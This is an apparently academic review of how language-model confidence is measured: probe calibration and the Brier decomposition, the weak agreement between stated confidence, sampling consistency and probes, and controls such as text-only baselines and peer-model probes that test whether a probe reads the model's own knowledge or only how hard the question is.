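Here p is the forecast, π(p) is the share of correct answers among those with forecast p, and π̄ is the share of correct answers overall (the base rate). Reliability is a squared calibration error, so lower is better, and it is unrelated to the reliability of a psychological test. Resolution is higher when answers with different forecasts differ more in how often they are correct. Uncertainty depends only on the base rate.

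For the easy/hard probe, reliability is 0. The base rate is 0.6 and each group's accuracy differs from it by 0.3, so resolution is 0.3² = 0.09. Uncertainty is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The Brier score is 0 − 0.09 + 0.24 = 0.15.

A forecaster who gives 0.6 for every answer is also perfectly calibrated, because 60% of the answers are right. Siegert points out that such a forecaster has zero resolution and a Brier score equal to the uncertainty term. A forecast with a higher Brier score is therefore worse than always giving the base rate. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) extends the same three-part split to the other common scoring rules, so the argument also holds for the logarithmic score.

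Now suppose the model does have an internal estimate, and it is 0.95 for all 200 answers. An instrument that read this estimate perfectly would output 0.95 every time.

| Output | Calibration error | AUROC | Reliability | Resolution | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy/hard probe | 0 | 0.81 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Base rate, always 0.6 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Exact reading of the model's estimate, always 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.36 |

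The only row that measures the model's confidence has the worst Brier score and calibration error. The first two rows would be the same even if the model had no estimate.

### How training produces calibration

Most probes learn by minimising a proper scoring rule, which is one that gives the best expected score to a forecaster who states the true probability. The squared error is an example, and so is cross-entropy, the usual choice for probes. To see what this does, take all the answers to which a probe gives the same output v, and let f be the fraction of them that are right. Their average squared error is

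$$f(1-v)^2 + (1-f)v^2 = (v-f)^2 + f(1-f)$$

The last term doesn't depend on v, so the error is smallest when v equals f, which is when the probe is calibrated. If the probe in the example had started by giving 0.7 to easy questions, its error on them would have been 0.13. Moving the output to 0.9 would reduce the error to 0.09, so training moves the output in that direction.

*When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) proves that a predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when no remapping of its outputs would lower a strictly proper loss. It also shows, with a counterexample, that training doesn't guarantee this. The example has equal numbers of wrong and right cases, with the wrong ones spread evenly from −3 to 1 and the right ones from −1 to 3. The true probability of being right is therefore 0 below −1, 0.5 between −1 and 1, and 1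 above 1. A linear probe is usually a logistic regression, which can only fit a smooth S-shaped curve to these three steps, so it is badly calibrated even at its lowest possible loss. A probe's poor calibration may therefore come from its simple form, while good calibration is roughly what one would expect from training the probe, whatever is inside the model.

*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* proves that the best possible version of its "confidence probe" under a strictly proper loss outputs the expected correctness given the hidden states. If those hidden states held only the model's own estimate of 0.95, for answers that are right 60% of the time, the best possible probe would output 0.6, so training the probe would correct the model's overconfidence instead of reproducing it.

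This correction depends on the training questions. Hager, Zeng and Andrews (2026), in *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models*, trained a probe on easy questions, most of which Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly. On another easy science test, where the model got 93% right, the probe's calibration error was 0.066. On GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions where the model got 25% right, the error was 0.728, as would be expected if the probe's outputs stayed near 0.97. Even on the easy test, the probe's Brier score was 0.070, slightly worse than the 0.066 from always predicting the 93% base rate.

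Hager and colleagues argue that a probe trained on easy questions can't learn to recognise the model's internal representation of uncertainty because it never encounters it. A simpler explanation is that the probe had learned little more than the success rate on its training questions. To fix the problem, Hager and colleagues added random noise to the model's attention layers while collecting training data, which made the model answer more questions wrongly. They then applied the new probe to the unmodified model. The calibration error on GPQA fell to 0.275, but the AUROC rose only from 0.550 to 0.592. The AUROC fell in six of twelve combinations of model, test and probe position. These results fit the simpler explanation, although Hager and colleagues report that some other ways of making the model less accurate did not help.

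This does not explain every calibrated probe. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* trained a probe on trivia questions that Qwen3-14B answered correctly 73% of the time. On a different set, which the model answered correctly only 27% of the time, the probe's calibration error was still low, at 0.014. Its Brier score was 0.097, better than the 0.196 it would have received for always stating the new base rate. The model's hidden states must therefore carry information about which questions it can answer. That information could be the model's estimate of its own success, or something simpler, such as how familiar the names in the question are.

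### An uneven comparison with stated confidence

A probe is trained on thousands of answers marked right or wrong, whereas a model's stated confidence usually isn't corrected against such labels. In Sarfati and colleagues' data, forecasts that the model put at 0.93 came true 70% of the time, and those it put at 0.75 came true 44% of the time. Anyone with the labels could replace 0.93 with 0.70 and 0.75 with 0.44, which would remove much of the calibration error without using the model's hidden states. For this reason, *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) treats P(True) and P(IK) as probabilities of being correct only after recalibrating them on labelled items.

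Probes are trained on labels marking which answers are correct, and their lead over signals taken from the model's output often shrinks when those signals are fitted to the labels too. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, a probe had the lowest calibration error of six signals before any adjustment. After the researchers fitted a logistic curve to each signal, the output signals came much closer, though a linear probe kept a slight lead on the Brier score. Sarfati and colleagues made a similar comparison on competition mathematics. For a version of Qwen3-8B trained to state calibrated confidence, the stated confidence had a lower calibration error than the probe after rescaling (0.125 against 0.143). For the original Qwen3-8B, the probe stayed far ahead, at 0.083 against 0.270 for the best rescaled output signal. Access to labels therefore explains some of the probes' advantage,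 but not always all of it.

The choice of test questions can also favour the probe. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* selects questions so that neither right nor wrong answers exceed 65% of the total, and keeps the same balance in training and testing. Suppose a model states 0.9 confidence on every problem in an arithmetic set and gets 90% of them right, so it is perfectly calibrated. If researchers drop right answers until only 65% of the remaining answers are right, the model's stated confidence is 0.25 too high, while a probe trained on the reduced set learns the new rate. The probes in that paper also had AUROCs 0.05 to 0.15 higher than stated confidence, which the change of balance doesn't explain.

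### When prediction is enough

Someone who only wants to catch errors can reasonably ignore this distinction. If a reviewer has time to check 100 of the 200 answers in the example, they can use the easy/hard probe to pick out the 100 hard questions and find 70 of the 80 errors. Checking at random would find about 40. The probe is useful even if the model has no confidence at all. The same is true of a probe used to decide when to look up a document or use more computation on a question. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* is aimed at such uses, and its predictor needs only the question, so it takes less than half the computation of a probe that has to wait for the answer.

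A probe that only predicts whether answers are correct can also be used to teach a model to state better-calibrated confidence. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* gives an example in which the model named York as the first British city to be a European City of Culture and put its confidence at 85%. The right answer is Glasgow. The probe's output was 0.665, so the researchers changed the stated figure to 66 and used the edited text as training data. Training on many such examples reduced the calibration error on unfamiliar question sets from 0.542 to 0.113. This result is useful whether or not 0.665 was the model's own estimate.

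For these uses, a probe still has to catch the errors that matter. The easy/hard probe misses all ten errors on easy questions, and a probe with a good overall score on real data can miss a similar group of errors. The "confidence probe" in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* was well calibrated overall, but with a cutoff of 0.5 it missed 81% of the failed solutions in which the larger of two models had gone past a point of no return partway through. It missed 47% of those that another attempt could have rescued.

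### When the stronger claim is needed

An auditor who accuses a model of concealing doubt needs evidence that the model had that doubt. Sarfati and colleagues call their probe a "lie detector" based on an experiment in which they removed news articles from the prompt one at a time. In 107 cases, the model's stated probability shifted noticeably but its written reasoning did not, and the probe's output moved in the same direction as the stated probability in 78.5% of them. The probe may have detected an influence that the model left out of its reasoning. But the model was right at least 86% of the time when an article contained the answer, and only about 30% of the time otherwise. A probe trained on correctness could therefore have learned to detect helpful articles, and its output would then move when one was removed, whether or not the model's own estimate changed.

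The same problem arises when researchers use probes to attribute beliefs. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) trains a probe to sort statements into true, false and neither, and treats every statement classified as true as something the model believes, even if the statement is false. The probe's mistakes therefore become findings about the model's beliefs, so the method needs evidence that the model makes the same mistakes. Different probes can also give opposite findings. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* compares the "confidence probe" with another probe on the same hidden states. Given one solution that had passed the point of no return and one that was still recoverable, the confidence probe scored the unrecoverable one higher 76% of the time, and the other probe did so 40% of the time. The probes differed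 in their labels and in several details of training. At most one of these orderings can match the model's confidence, and we can't tell which from accuracy alone.

The stronger claim also matters when the model is trained further. A probe that relies on the familiarity of a question may stop working once the model has learned new facts or been taught to decline unfamiliar questions. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) addresses this by updating its "confidence probe" alongside the model, using newly sampled answers marked right or wrong, so that the probe "stays matched" to what the model now produces. This works as long as someone can mark the answers. Without an answer key, anyone who keeps using an old probe needs to know what it depends on in the hidden states and whether training has changed that. Training could move even a genuine internal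 estimate to a different direction or layer.

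## Do different measures of a model's confidence agree?

If a language model has an estimate of whether its answer is right, more than one method should detect it. Answers that a probe scores low should also tend to have low stated confidence and to change when the question is asked again. This agreement is the convergent evidence that Campbell and Fiske asked for. Researchers can look for it without an answer key, but they need reliable measures, because noise lowers any correlation.

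Early comparisons of several methods mostly didn't test for agreement. In *Factual Confidence of LLMs*, Mahaut, Aina and colleagues (2024) tested five kinds of method on eight open models with up to 47 billion parameters. They noted that nobody knew how closely the methods' estimates aligned, but they ranked the methods by how well each separated true statements from false ones, or questions the model would answer correctly from those it wouldn't. Trained probes came first. More recently, in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) ranked four measures by calibration in seven languages. Output probability did best, followed by sampling agreement, phrases such as "probably", and stated numbers. These rankings help someone choose a predictor, but they don't show whether the methods assign low confidence to the same answers.

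### A pre-registered audit

In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) tested directly whether different measures of a model's confidence agree. They pre-registered the study, fixing their hypotheses and pass marks before seeing the results. They used five models from the open Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Four are tuned to follow instructions, and the fifth is the untuned "base" version of the largest.

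Three of the six question sets test factual recall. Two come from PopQA, one about well-known subjects and one about obscure ones, and the third is SimpleQA, a set of short questions designed to be hard. The other three test mathematics. One is school arithmetic from GSM8K, and the other two are the easier and harder problems from the MATH collection. Each of the thirty combinations of model and question set, which the researchers call cells, has 500 questions.

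The researchers asked each model for its confidence and sampled ten answers per question to measure sampling agreement. They also trained linear probes on the hidden state at the last token of the prompt.

### Three ways of asking

*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of reliability. Test-retest reliability is consistency when the same prompt is run again, and parallel-forms reliability is consistency across prompts that mean the same thing but differ in wording. Ghosh and colleagues tested the parallel-forms kind with three formats:

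- a whole number from 0 to 100
- one of five labels, from "certain" to "no idea"
- a choice to answer or pass, with 1 point for a right answer, −2 for a wrong one and 0 for passing

They required a rank correlation of at least 0.60 between each pair. A rank correlation compares only how two measures order the questions. The correlation was 0.13 between the numbers and the labels, 0.25 between the labels and the choice to answer, and −0.07 between the numbers and the choice to answer.

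One reason is that the models' stated confidence hardly varied. Of 15,000 responses, 13,121 were 90 or higher, which leaves few differences for another measure to match. The models' choices also contradicted their stated confidence. A model with probability p of being right has an expected score of p − 2(1 − p), or 3p − 2, if it answers, so it should answer whenever p is above two-thirds. A model that is at least 90% sure should therefore never pass, but the models passed on 26.8% of the questions where they had stated 90 or more.

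Other small models also tend to state very high confidence. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage. Changing the scale may not help, since models' ratings in *Rescaling confidence* (2026) still clustered near the top when the scale ran from 60 to 100.

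This crowding can make stated confidence look more reliable than it is. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) gave 11 models ten wordings of the instruction to answer a question. When a model's answer kept the same meaning across wordings, its stated confidence had an average standard deviation of 0.01 to 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. But a model that always gave 95% would have a standard deviation of zero. If nearly every question gets 95%, a two-point shift is enough to change how the questions rank by confidence.

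### How a correlation of 0.086 became 0.83

When Ghosh and colleagues pooled the test questions from all cells, raw stated confidence and raw probe output had a rank correlation of 0.086. After they calibrated each measure within each cell, so that its values matched how often answers in that cell were right, the pooled correlation rose to 0.83. They attribute most of the rise to differences in difficulty between cells.

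A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model gets 50% right on one question set and 10% on another of the same size. After calibration, any two measures will average 0.5 on the first set and 0.1 on the second. Suppose also that each measure varies around those averages with a standard deviation of 0.09, and that within each set the two measures are completely unrelated. The averages lie 0.2 above and below the overall mean, so they give the two measures a shared variance of 0.2² = 0.04. Each measure also has a variance of 0.09² ≈ 0.008 of its own. The pooled correlation is

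$$r = \frac{0.04}{0.04 + 0.0081} \approx 0.83$$

The measures agree only about which set is easier, and they got that information from the answer key during calibration. (This is an ordinary correlation, but a rank correlation rises for the same reason.)

Averages can mislead in a similar way without any calibration. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared stated confidence with output probability in 30 models on eight classification tasks. When they averaged both measures for each combination of model, task and prompt, the averages correlated at 0.48. Across individual questions within a combination, which is the correlation someone needs when deciding which answers to check, the figure was only 0.135 on average. Much of the 0.48 arose because instruction-tuned models scored higher than base models on both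 measures. Among the instruction-tuned models alone, the averages were uncorrelated (−0.005).

### What these probes learned to predict

Ghosh and colleagues trained their probes on whether the model's answers to a question were consistent, rather than on whether they were correct, as with the probes in the previous section. For each question, they computed the semantic entropy of the ten sampled answers and labelled the question "inconsistent" if its entropy was above the median for its cell.

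A probe trained on this label can't simply reproduce the answer key. The researchers found that the probe agreed moderately with sampling agreement in most cells, but this is weak convergent evidence because the sampled answers supplied the training labels. The correlation of 0.086 is between stated confidence and predicted inconsistency, and a probe trained on correctness might give a different figure. Inconsistency and correctness labels can differ widely. On TruthfulQA's popular misconceptions, Cho and colleagues got an AUROC of only 0.58 from semantic entropy, while their correctness probes reached between 0.77 and 0.92.

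Splitting at the median labels about half the questions in every cell as inconsistent, however hard the cell is. The split therefore also removed most differences in difficulty between cells from the probe's raw output, but calibration restored them.

The probes may also have relied on the wording of the questions. Ghosh and colleagues trained a second classifier that used only word counts from the prompt, with more weight on rare words. They compared it with the probe at the earliest depth where the probe's AUROC reached 0.65 and remained at or above it at the next depth tested. This depth averaged 7% of the way through the network for factual questions and 28% for mathematics. There, the probe failed to beat the word counts in 12 of 24 usable cells, including 9 of the 11 factual ones. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model on well-known PopQA subjects, the probe had an AUROC of 0.864 at that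 depth, compared with 0.882 for the word counts. The probe's best layer reached 0.941, so deeper hidden states held information that the word counts lacked. The best layer beat the word counts in all 24 cells, but this was guaranteed because the researchers had kept only cells where some layer did.

### The same 842 questions

All three measures were available for 842 test questions from ten cells. The models answered 28% of these questions correctly. Resolution is a term in Murphy's decomposition of the Brier score, and higher values are better.

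| Measure, after calibration | Calibration error (15 bins) | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence (labels) | 0.037 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.050 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Sampling agreement | 0.070 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Stated confidence had the best calibration error but the worst Brier score. In nine of the ten cells, its calibrated value never exceeded 0.50, so it stayed near the base rate and barely separated right answers from wrong ones. Sampling agreement had about twice the resolution of stated confidence. The difference within cells may be larger, because all three measures gained the same information from calibration about which cells were easy.

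Most of the pre-registered hypotheses did badly:

- **Stated confidence keeps its order across formats.** This failed, with all three correlations far below 0.60.
- **Sampling agreement is the best calibrated measure, followed by the probe and stated confidence.** This failed too. On the larger test set, where the measures cover different questions, their calibration errors were 0.043, 0.037 and 0.036, too close to tell apart.
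- **Disagreements between measures fall into distinct types that depend on features of the question.** The data didn't support this. With a cutoff of 0.5, there were 90 cases of low stated confidence in a consistent answer and 9 of the reverse, but mainly because calibrated stated confidence so rarely passed 0.5.
- **Instruction tuning changes how well the measures agree.** The researchers couldn't test this, because the base model used essentially two of the five labels.
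- **Probes become informative at earlier layers for recall than for mathematics, and at earlier layers in larger models.** The recall part passed its planned test narrowly and a follow-up test, designed after the first results, more clearly. Model size made no reliable difference.

The study covers models from one family, none with more than 7 billion parameters. Each cell has 500 questions instead of the planned 2,000, and 100 of the 500 were for testing. The matched comparison uses only a third of the cells.

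### Larger models

Stated confidence can be much more reliable in larger models. *Look It Up* (2025) asked GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet for their confidence on 100 questions, using two different wordings, and the two sets of answers correlated at 0.84 to 0.88. This was an easier test than Ghosh and colleagues', since the models had to give a number between 0 and 1 under both wordings.

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, ran a harder test. Four models gave their confidence both as a number from 0 to 100 and as one of ten labelled classes, and Kumaran compared both with the model's probability for the option it chose. The questions were multiple-choice, some adapted from SimpleQA and some from MMLU-Pro, a difficult exam-style test. Each rank correlation below is for one model on one question set, so differences between sets can't inflate it.

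| Model and questions | Classes and numbers | Classes and output probability | Numbers and output probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, SimpleQA | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| Gemma 4 31B, SimpleQA | 0.51 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| GPT-4o, SimpleQA | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| Qwen 3 235B, SimpleQA | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.51 |
| Gemma 3 27B, MMLU-Pro | 0.03 | 0.17 | −0.11 |
| Gemma 4 31B, MMLU-Pro | 0.09 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
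| GPT-4o, MMLU-Pro | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Qwen 3 235B, MMLU-Pro | 0.46 | 0.32 | 0.43 |

Most of these figures are well above those in the small Qwen models, but no pair of stated-confidence formats would have passed Ghosh and colleagues' 0.60 threshold. Gemma 4's 0.09 is not very informative, because over 98% of the confidence numbers it gave on MMLU-Pro were 100. On SimpleQA, Qwen 3's stated numbers agreed more with output probability than with its stated classes. This is odd, because two ways of asking for confidence should agree with each other better than either does with a different method.

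Output probability has a reliability problem as well. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, kept each model's answer fixed and changed the text before it. The answers had an average probability of 0.149 after the question alone and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced them. The ranking of answers by probability also changed, raising the AUROC from 0.568 to 0.757. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.702, which was higher than output probability's after the question alone but lower than its AUROC after the original prompt. The effect also appeared in models with up to 72 billion parameters.

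*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found that average stated confidence was 25 to 60 percentage points above output probability on the same items. This gap alone would not matter, because two measures can differ in level and still rank items in the same order, just as temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit put days in the same order from coldest to hottest.

### Three explanations for weak agreement

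The measures may agree weakly because they are noisy. If we treat the 0.13 between numbers and labels as the reliability of stated confidence, the attenuation formula caps its correlation with even a perfect measure at about 0.36. We therefore can't infer much from the 0.086 for the small Qwen models about whether a common quantity exists. Noise would be a more likely explanation if agreement rose as researchers averaged over more wordings and samples. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) found part of this pattern. The correlation between stated confidence and sampling agreement rose steadily with the number of samples, though it was lower in mathematics.

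Different wordings may also draw on a common source. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) looked for the internal components that drive stated confidence in the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on PopQA. Six to eight of the top ten components stayed the same under three other wordings. But a general tendency to state high numbers could produce the same overlap.

Alternatively, "confidence" may cover several quantities, in which case each measure should be reliable and should predict some behaviour that the others don't. Kumaran's results suggest this. Kumaran had each model answer and state its confidence, then asked in a separate prompt whether to give the answer to a user or abstain. After removing the part of stated confidence (in the class format) that output probability could predict, Kumaran found that the remainder still predicted abstention, with a median AUROC of 0.64, so it was not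 just noise. But it predicted correctness at only 0.49, about the level of guessing. Stated confidence therefore seems to include a willingness to give an answer that is separate from the evidence that the answer is right.

However, the remainder may partly reflect a shared method, because abstaining and stating a confidence are both replies to a question about the model's own answer. Self-ratings also tend to rise and fall together. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) used factor analysis to group ratings that do so, and in most models confidence fell into one group with ability, effort and understanding. A matrix like Campbell and Fiske's, with each quantity measured by two very different methods, would give better evidence that there are several quantities.

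Finally, the measures may have no quantity in common. Their correlations on a single question set would then stay near zero even after researchers made each measure reliable, or would vanish once researchers held difficulty and familiarity constant. If the reference text in the experiment suggested earlier raised stated confidence but left the probe's output and sampling agreement unchanged, it would be hard to argue that all three reflect a common estimate.

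The positive correlations in larger models are some evidence against this last explanation, but they are between stated confidence and output probability, not a probe. Question difficulty could also explain them, since it varies even within one set of questions.

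## Does the probe read the model or only the difficulty of the question?

A hidden state at the end of a question encodes a lot about the question, such as its subject, the names in it and how many steps the answer will need. These features also predict which questions models get wrong, so a probe that reads only difficulty might work just as well on another model's hidden states.

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, write the hidden state as two parts joined together:

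$$h \approx z_{\text{public}} \oplus z_{\text{private}}$$

The information a probe uses to predict whether a model will answer correctly can have a public part and a private part. Any model could take the public part from the question. The private part, called privileged knowledge, is specific to the model being probed and may, for example, reflect whether it retrieved the fact. A probe can predict correctness very well from the public part alone, so researchers need controls that separate the two.

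### Random labels

One early control tests whether a probe has found something in the hidden states or has memorised its training data. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that predict a word's part of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, a language model from 2018. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label from the 45 part-of-speech tags, kept that label wherever the word appeared, and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising the one assigned to each word.

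They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the random one. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the random one, so its selectivity was 26.0. A more powerful probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the second could have memorised most of its answers.

Barez and colleagues write that high selectivity shows that a representation "genuinely encodes" the property in question. For a confidence probe, high selectivity doesn't identify which property that is. Hidden states encode the difficulty of questions, so a probe that reads only difficulty will do well on correctness labels and badly on random ones. The random-label control is also too easy to pass here. It depends on the same words appearing in training and testing, but each question normally appears only once,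 and no probe can predict random labels for questions it has never seen. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects even to the original version, because a fixed label makes "love" always a noun or always a verb. The best strategy is then pure memorisation, which is unlike any real language task.

A more useful control preserves the suspected confound and randomises everything else. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes that predict whether patching in a hidden state from a chain of reasoning will succeed. Early states succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could score well by detecting only a state's position. The researchers shuffled the labels among states at the same position, which preserved each position's success rate but left nothing else for a probe to learn. For confidence,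 one could shuffle correctness labels among questions that are equally hard for other models. If a probe scored no higher on the real labels than a second probe did on the shuffled ones, it would have learned only difficulty.

### What the question's text gives away

Another approach is to give a classifier only the question's text, without the model's hidden states, as Ghosh and colleagues did with word counts. Kazei (2026) did this in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, using ConfabQA, a question set designed around an easily missed confound. Researchers often mix easy questions about events before a model's training cutoff with questions about later events. The model gets many of the first kind right and most of the second kind wrong, so a probe can predict correctness by detecting a date. In ConfabQA, text features alone identified which side of the cutoff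 a question was on with 94% to 95% accuracy.

To break the link, Kazei added obscure questions about earlier events, such as who won the Best Actor award at the 1968 Oscars. The answers were probably in the training data, but small models often get them wrong. Qwen3-1.7B answered 62% of the well-known questions correctly, 33% of the obscure ones and 20% of those about events after the cutoff.

Kazei compared each probe with the best of four baselines, the most generous of which used the question's subject area and expected difficulty. For Qwen3-1.7B, the correctness probe was 2.4 percentage points more accurate than the best baseline over all 784 questions, and 2.5 points less accurate on the obscure ones. Both differences are smaller than the 3 to 6 points by which accuracy varied between parts of the data. A probe that predicted whether the model would refuse or give a wrong answer beat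 its best baseline by 7.4 points. Kazei's explanation is that the model itself determines whether it refuses, whereas correctness is a relation between its answer and the world, and the model need not represent that relation.

On PopQA, with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the correctness probe for Llama 3.2 3B beat the best baseline by 24.9 points, compared with 4.4 for Qwen3-1.7B and 5.8 for the larger Qwen3-4B. Kazei points out that Llama's developers trained it to refuse questions it had been answering confidently but wrongly, and that the reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe no such step. If that explains the gap, training may have created the signal, and we shouldn't expect it in every model.

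Choosing the best of 29 layers gives the probe a slight advantage over four baselines, but far less than 25 points. A bigger worry is that a text baseline can't detect that a name is obscure if the name never appeared in its training data, while Llama's hidden states may well reflect that obscurity. Some of the 25 points could therefore still come from question difficulty that this baseline missed.

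### Floors and ceilings

These comparisons suggest that a probe's score means little until we know what a simpler method would have scored and what the best possible method could score. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, calls the first figure the floor, the second the ceiling and the gap between them the headroom. The share of the headroom that a probe recovers is

$$U = \frac{\text{probe} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

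Garg computes this using accuracy for categorical targets and R², the share of variance explained, for numerical ones. The same calculation gives a rough guide for AUROC.

In the earlier example of 200 questions, a probe that only separated easy questions from hard ones had an AUROC of 0.81. If a text classifier can make the same separation, the floor is 0.81. If the model always gives the same answer to the same question, the question determines whether the model is correct, so the ceiling is 1. A probe that scores 0.90 has then recovered 0.09/0.19, or about 47%, of the headroom.

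Now suppose the answers vary because software picks tokens at random, and each easy question has a 90% chance of a right answer and each hard one a 30% chance. Nothing in the hidden state at the question mark can predict those random choices, so the expected ceiling is also 0.81 and there is no headroom. A probe with an AUROC of 0.81 would match the best possible probe at that position, but its score would be no evidence that it read anything except difficulty.

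Garg calculated text-only floors for several well-known probing results. For two sets of statements comparing the sizes of numbers, the text alone predicted truth with 97% to 99% accuracy, so a probe trained and tested on either set shows little about the model. When Garg trained the text classifier on the number comparisons and tested it on Spanish–English translations, its accuracy fell to 49%, while the published probes reached 97% on the same test. Probes for a user's age, gender, education and social status scored 94% to 98%, close to the 92% to 98% scored by a text classifier reading the same conversations.

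Normalisation also affects comparisons across datasets. Garg trained a small transformer on a statistical task for which the floor and ceiling could be calculated exactly. A change in the data cut a probe's R² from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47. The share of the range between floor and ceiling that the probe recovered barely changed, from 0.78 to 0.82. If a confidence probe has a lower AUROC on mathematics than on trivia, the reason may likewise be a lower ceiling on mathematics.

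The method depends on the choice of floor, because a poor text classifier makes any probe look good. Nobody can estimate the ceiling for most language-model probes, so Garg sets it to 1, which can only make the recovered share look smaller.

### Another model's hidden states

A second language model's hidden states for the same question are a much more informative baseline than word counts, because they carry information about which names are obscure. Ashuach and colleagues trained pairs of probes to predict whether one model, the target, would answer a question correctly. Both probes in a pair were trained on the same labels for the target's correctness. The self-probe used the target's hidden states at the last token of the question, while the peer probe used another model's hidden states for the same question.

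The target models were Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, and each also served as a peer for the other two. Another probe used an embedding model, which converts text into vectors but doesn't write answers. Three question sets tested factual recall (TriviaQA, HotpotQA and Mintaka) and two tested mathematics (MATH and GSM1K).

On the full test sets, self-probes had no general advantage. In mathematics, other models' hidden states predicted each target's success as well as the target's own did. On factual questions, this was true for two of the three targets. The exception was Gemma. Its hidden states were also usually the best predictors of the other models' success, so they may just represent questions better.

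These results do not settle whether models have privileged knowledge, because the comparison would hide such knowledge if both models had it. Any two models were right or wrong together on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones. A probe on Llama's hidden states could therefore detect that Llama was about to answer correctly and predict Qwen's success as well.

Ashuach and colleagues therefore tested the probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong, but trained them on the full range of questions. Within the test subset, the target is right exactly when the peer is wrong, so a peer probe trained on that subset could learn to detect the peer's own success and output the opposite. It would then predict the target's success without any information from the target.

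On these disagreements, self-probes beat peer probes for all three targets on all three factual sets, whether the probes were linear or small neural networks. They had no advantage in mathematics. The factual advantage appeared between 25% and 40% of the way through the network and then grew, as we would expect if it came from the model's attempt to retrieve the fact.

The researchers repeated the analysis with Qwen3-32B as a fourth target and an additional, stronger peer. The table gives the self-probe's AUROC minus that of the best peer probe, averaged over layers. Asterisks mark statistically significant differences.

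| Target | TriviaQA, all | TriviaQA, disagreements | HotpotQA, all | HotpotQA, disagreements | Mintaka, all | Mintaka, disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.018* | 0.034* | 0.021* | 0.025* | 0.017* | 0.023 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.000 | 0.018* | −0.012 | 0.020* | 0.002 | 0.032* |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.010 | 0.015* | −0.007 | 0.015* | −0.005 | 0.016 |
| Qwen3-32B | −0.010 | 0.022* | −0.006 | 0.015* | −0.014 | 0.000 |

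Ashuach and colleagues describe the factual advantage as about 5%, which is a share of the distance between the peer probe's AUROC and a perfect score, not five points of AUROC. For Gemma on TriviaQA, the advantage of 0.034 is 6.8% of that distance, so the distance is 0.034/0.068 = 0.50. The best peer probe therefore had an AUROC of 0.50, no better than guessing, and the self-probe had about 0.53. Even at the best layer, the self-probe reached only about 0.56. The advantage is statistically detectable, but on these questions it would hardly help anyone decide which answers to trust.

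### Could a shift in the questions explain the advantage?

Models tend to disagree on questions near the limits of their knowledge. The hidden states for these questions may differ from most of those in the training data, and self-probes might perform better under this shift for reasons unrelated to privileged knowledge. Ashuach and colleagues reply that a general shift should reduce the performance of both kinds of probe equally, but the performance of the peer probes fell much more than that of the self-probes.

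This reply is only partly convincing, because selecting disagreements puts peer probes at a disadvantage. The peer is right only where the target is wrong, so anything a peer probe detects about the peer's own success predicts the target's failure. This can push a peer probe below 0.5. In the published figures, the best peer probe scores about 0.48 at the best layer for Gemma on TriviaQA.

Suppose Llama had privileged knowledge and Gemma had none. On questions where the two models disagree, Llama's privileged knowledge would make a probe on Llama's hidden states worse at predicting whether Gemma was right. Gemma's self-probe would then do better than that probe, even though Gemma's hidden states held no privileged knowledge. An advantage for one target is therefore evidence that some model in the comparison has privileged knowledge, but not necessarily the target. A cleaner test would hold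 the peer's result fixed, for example by using only the questions Llama got wrong. One could then check whether Gemma's self-probe separates the questions Gemma got right from those it got wrong better than a probe on Llama's hidden states does.

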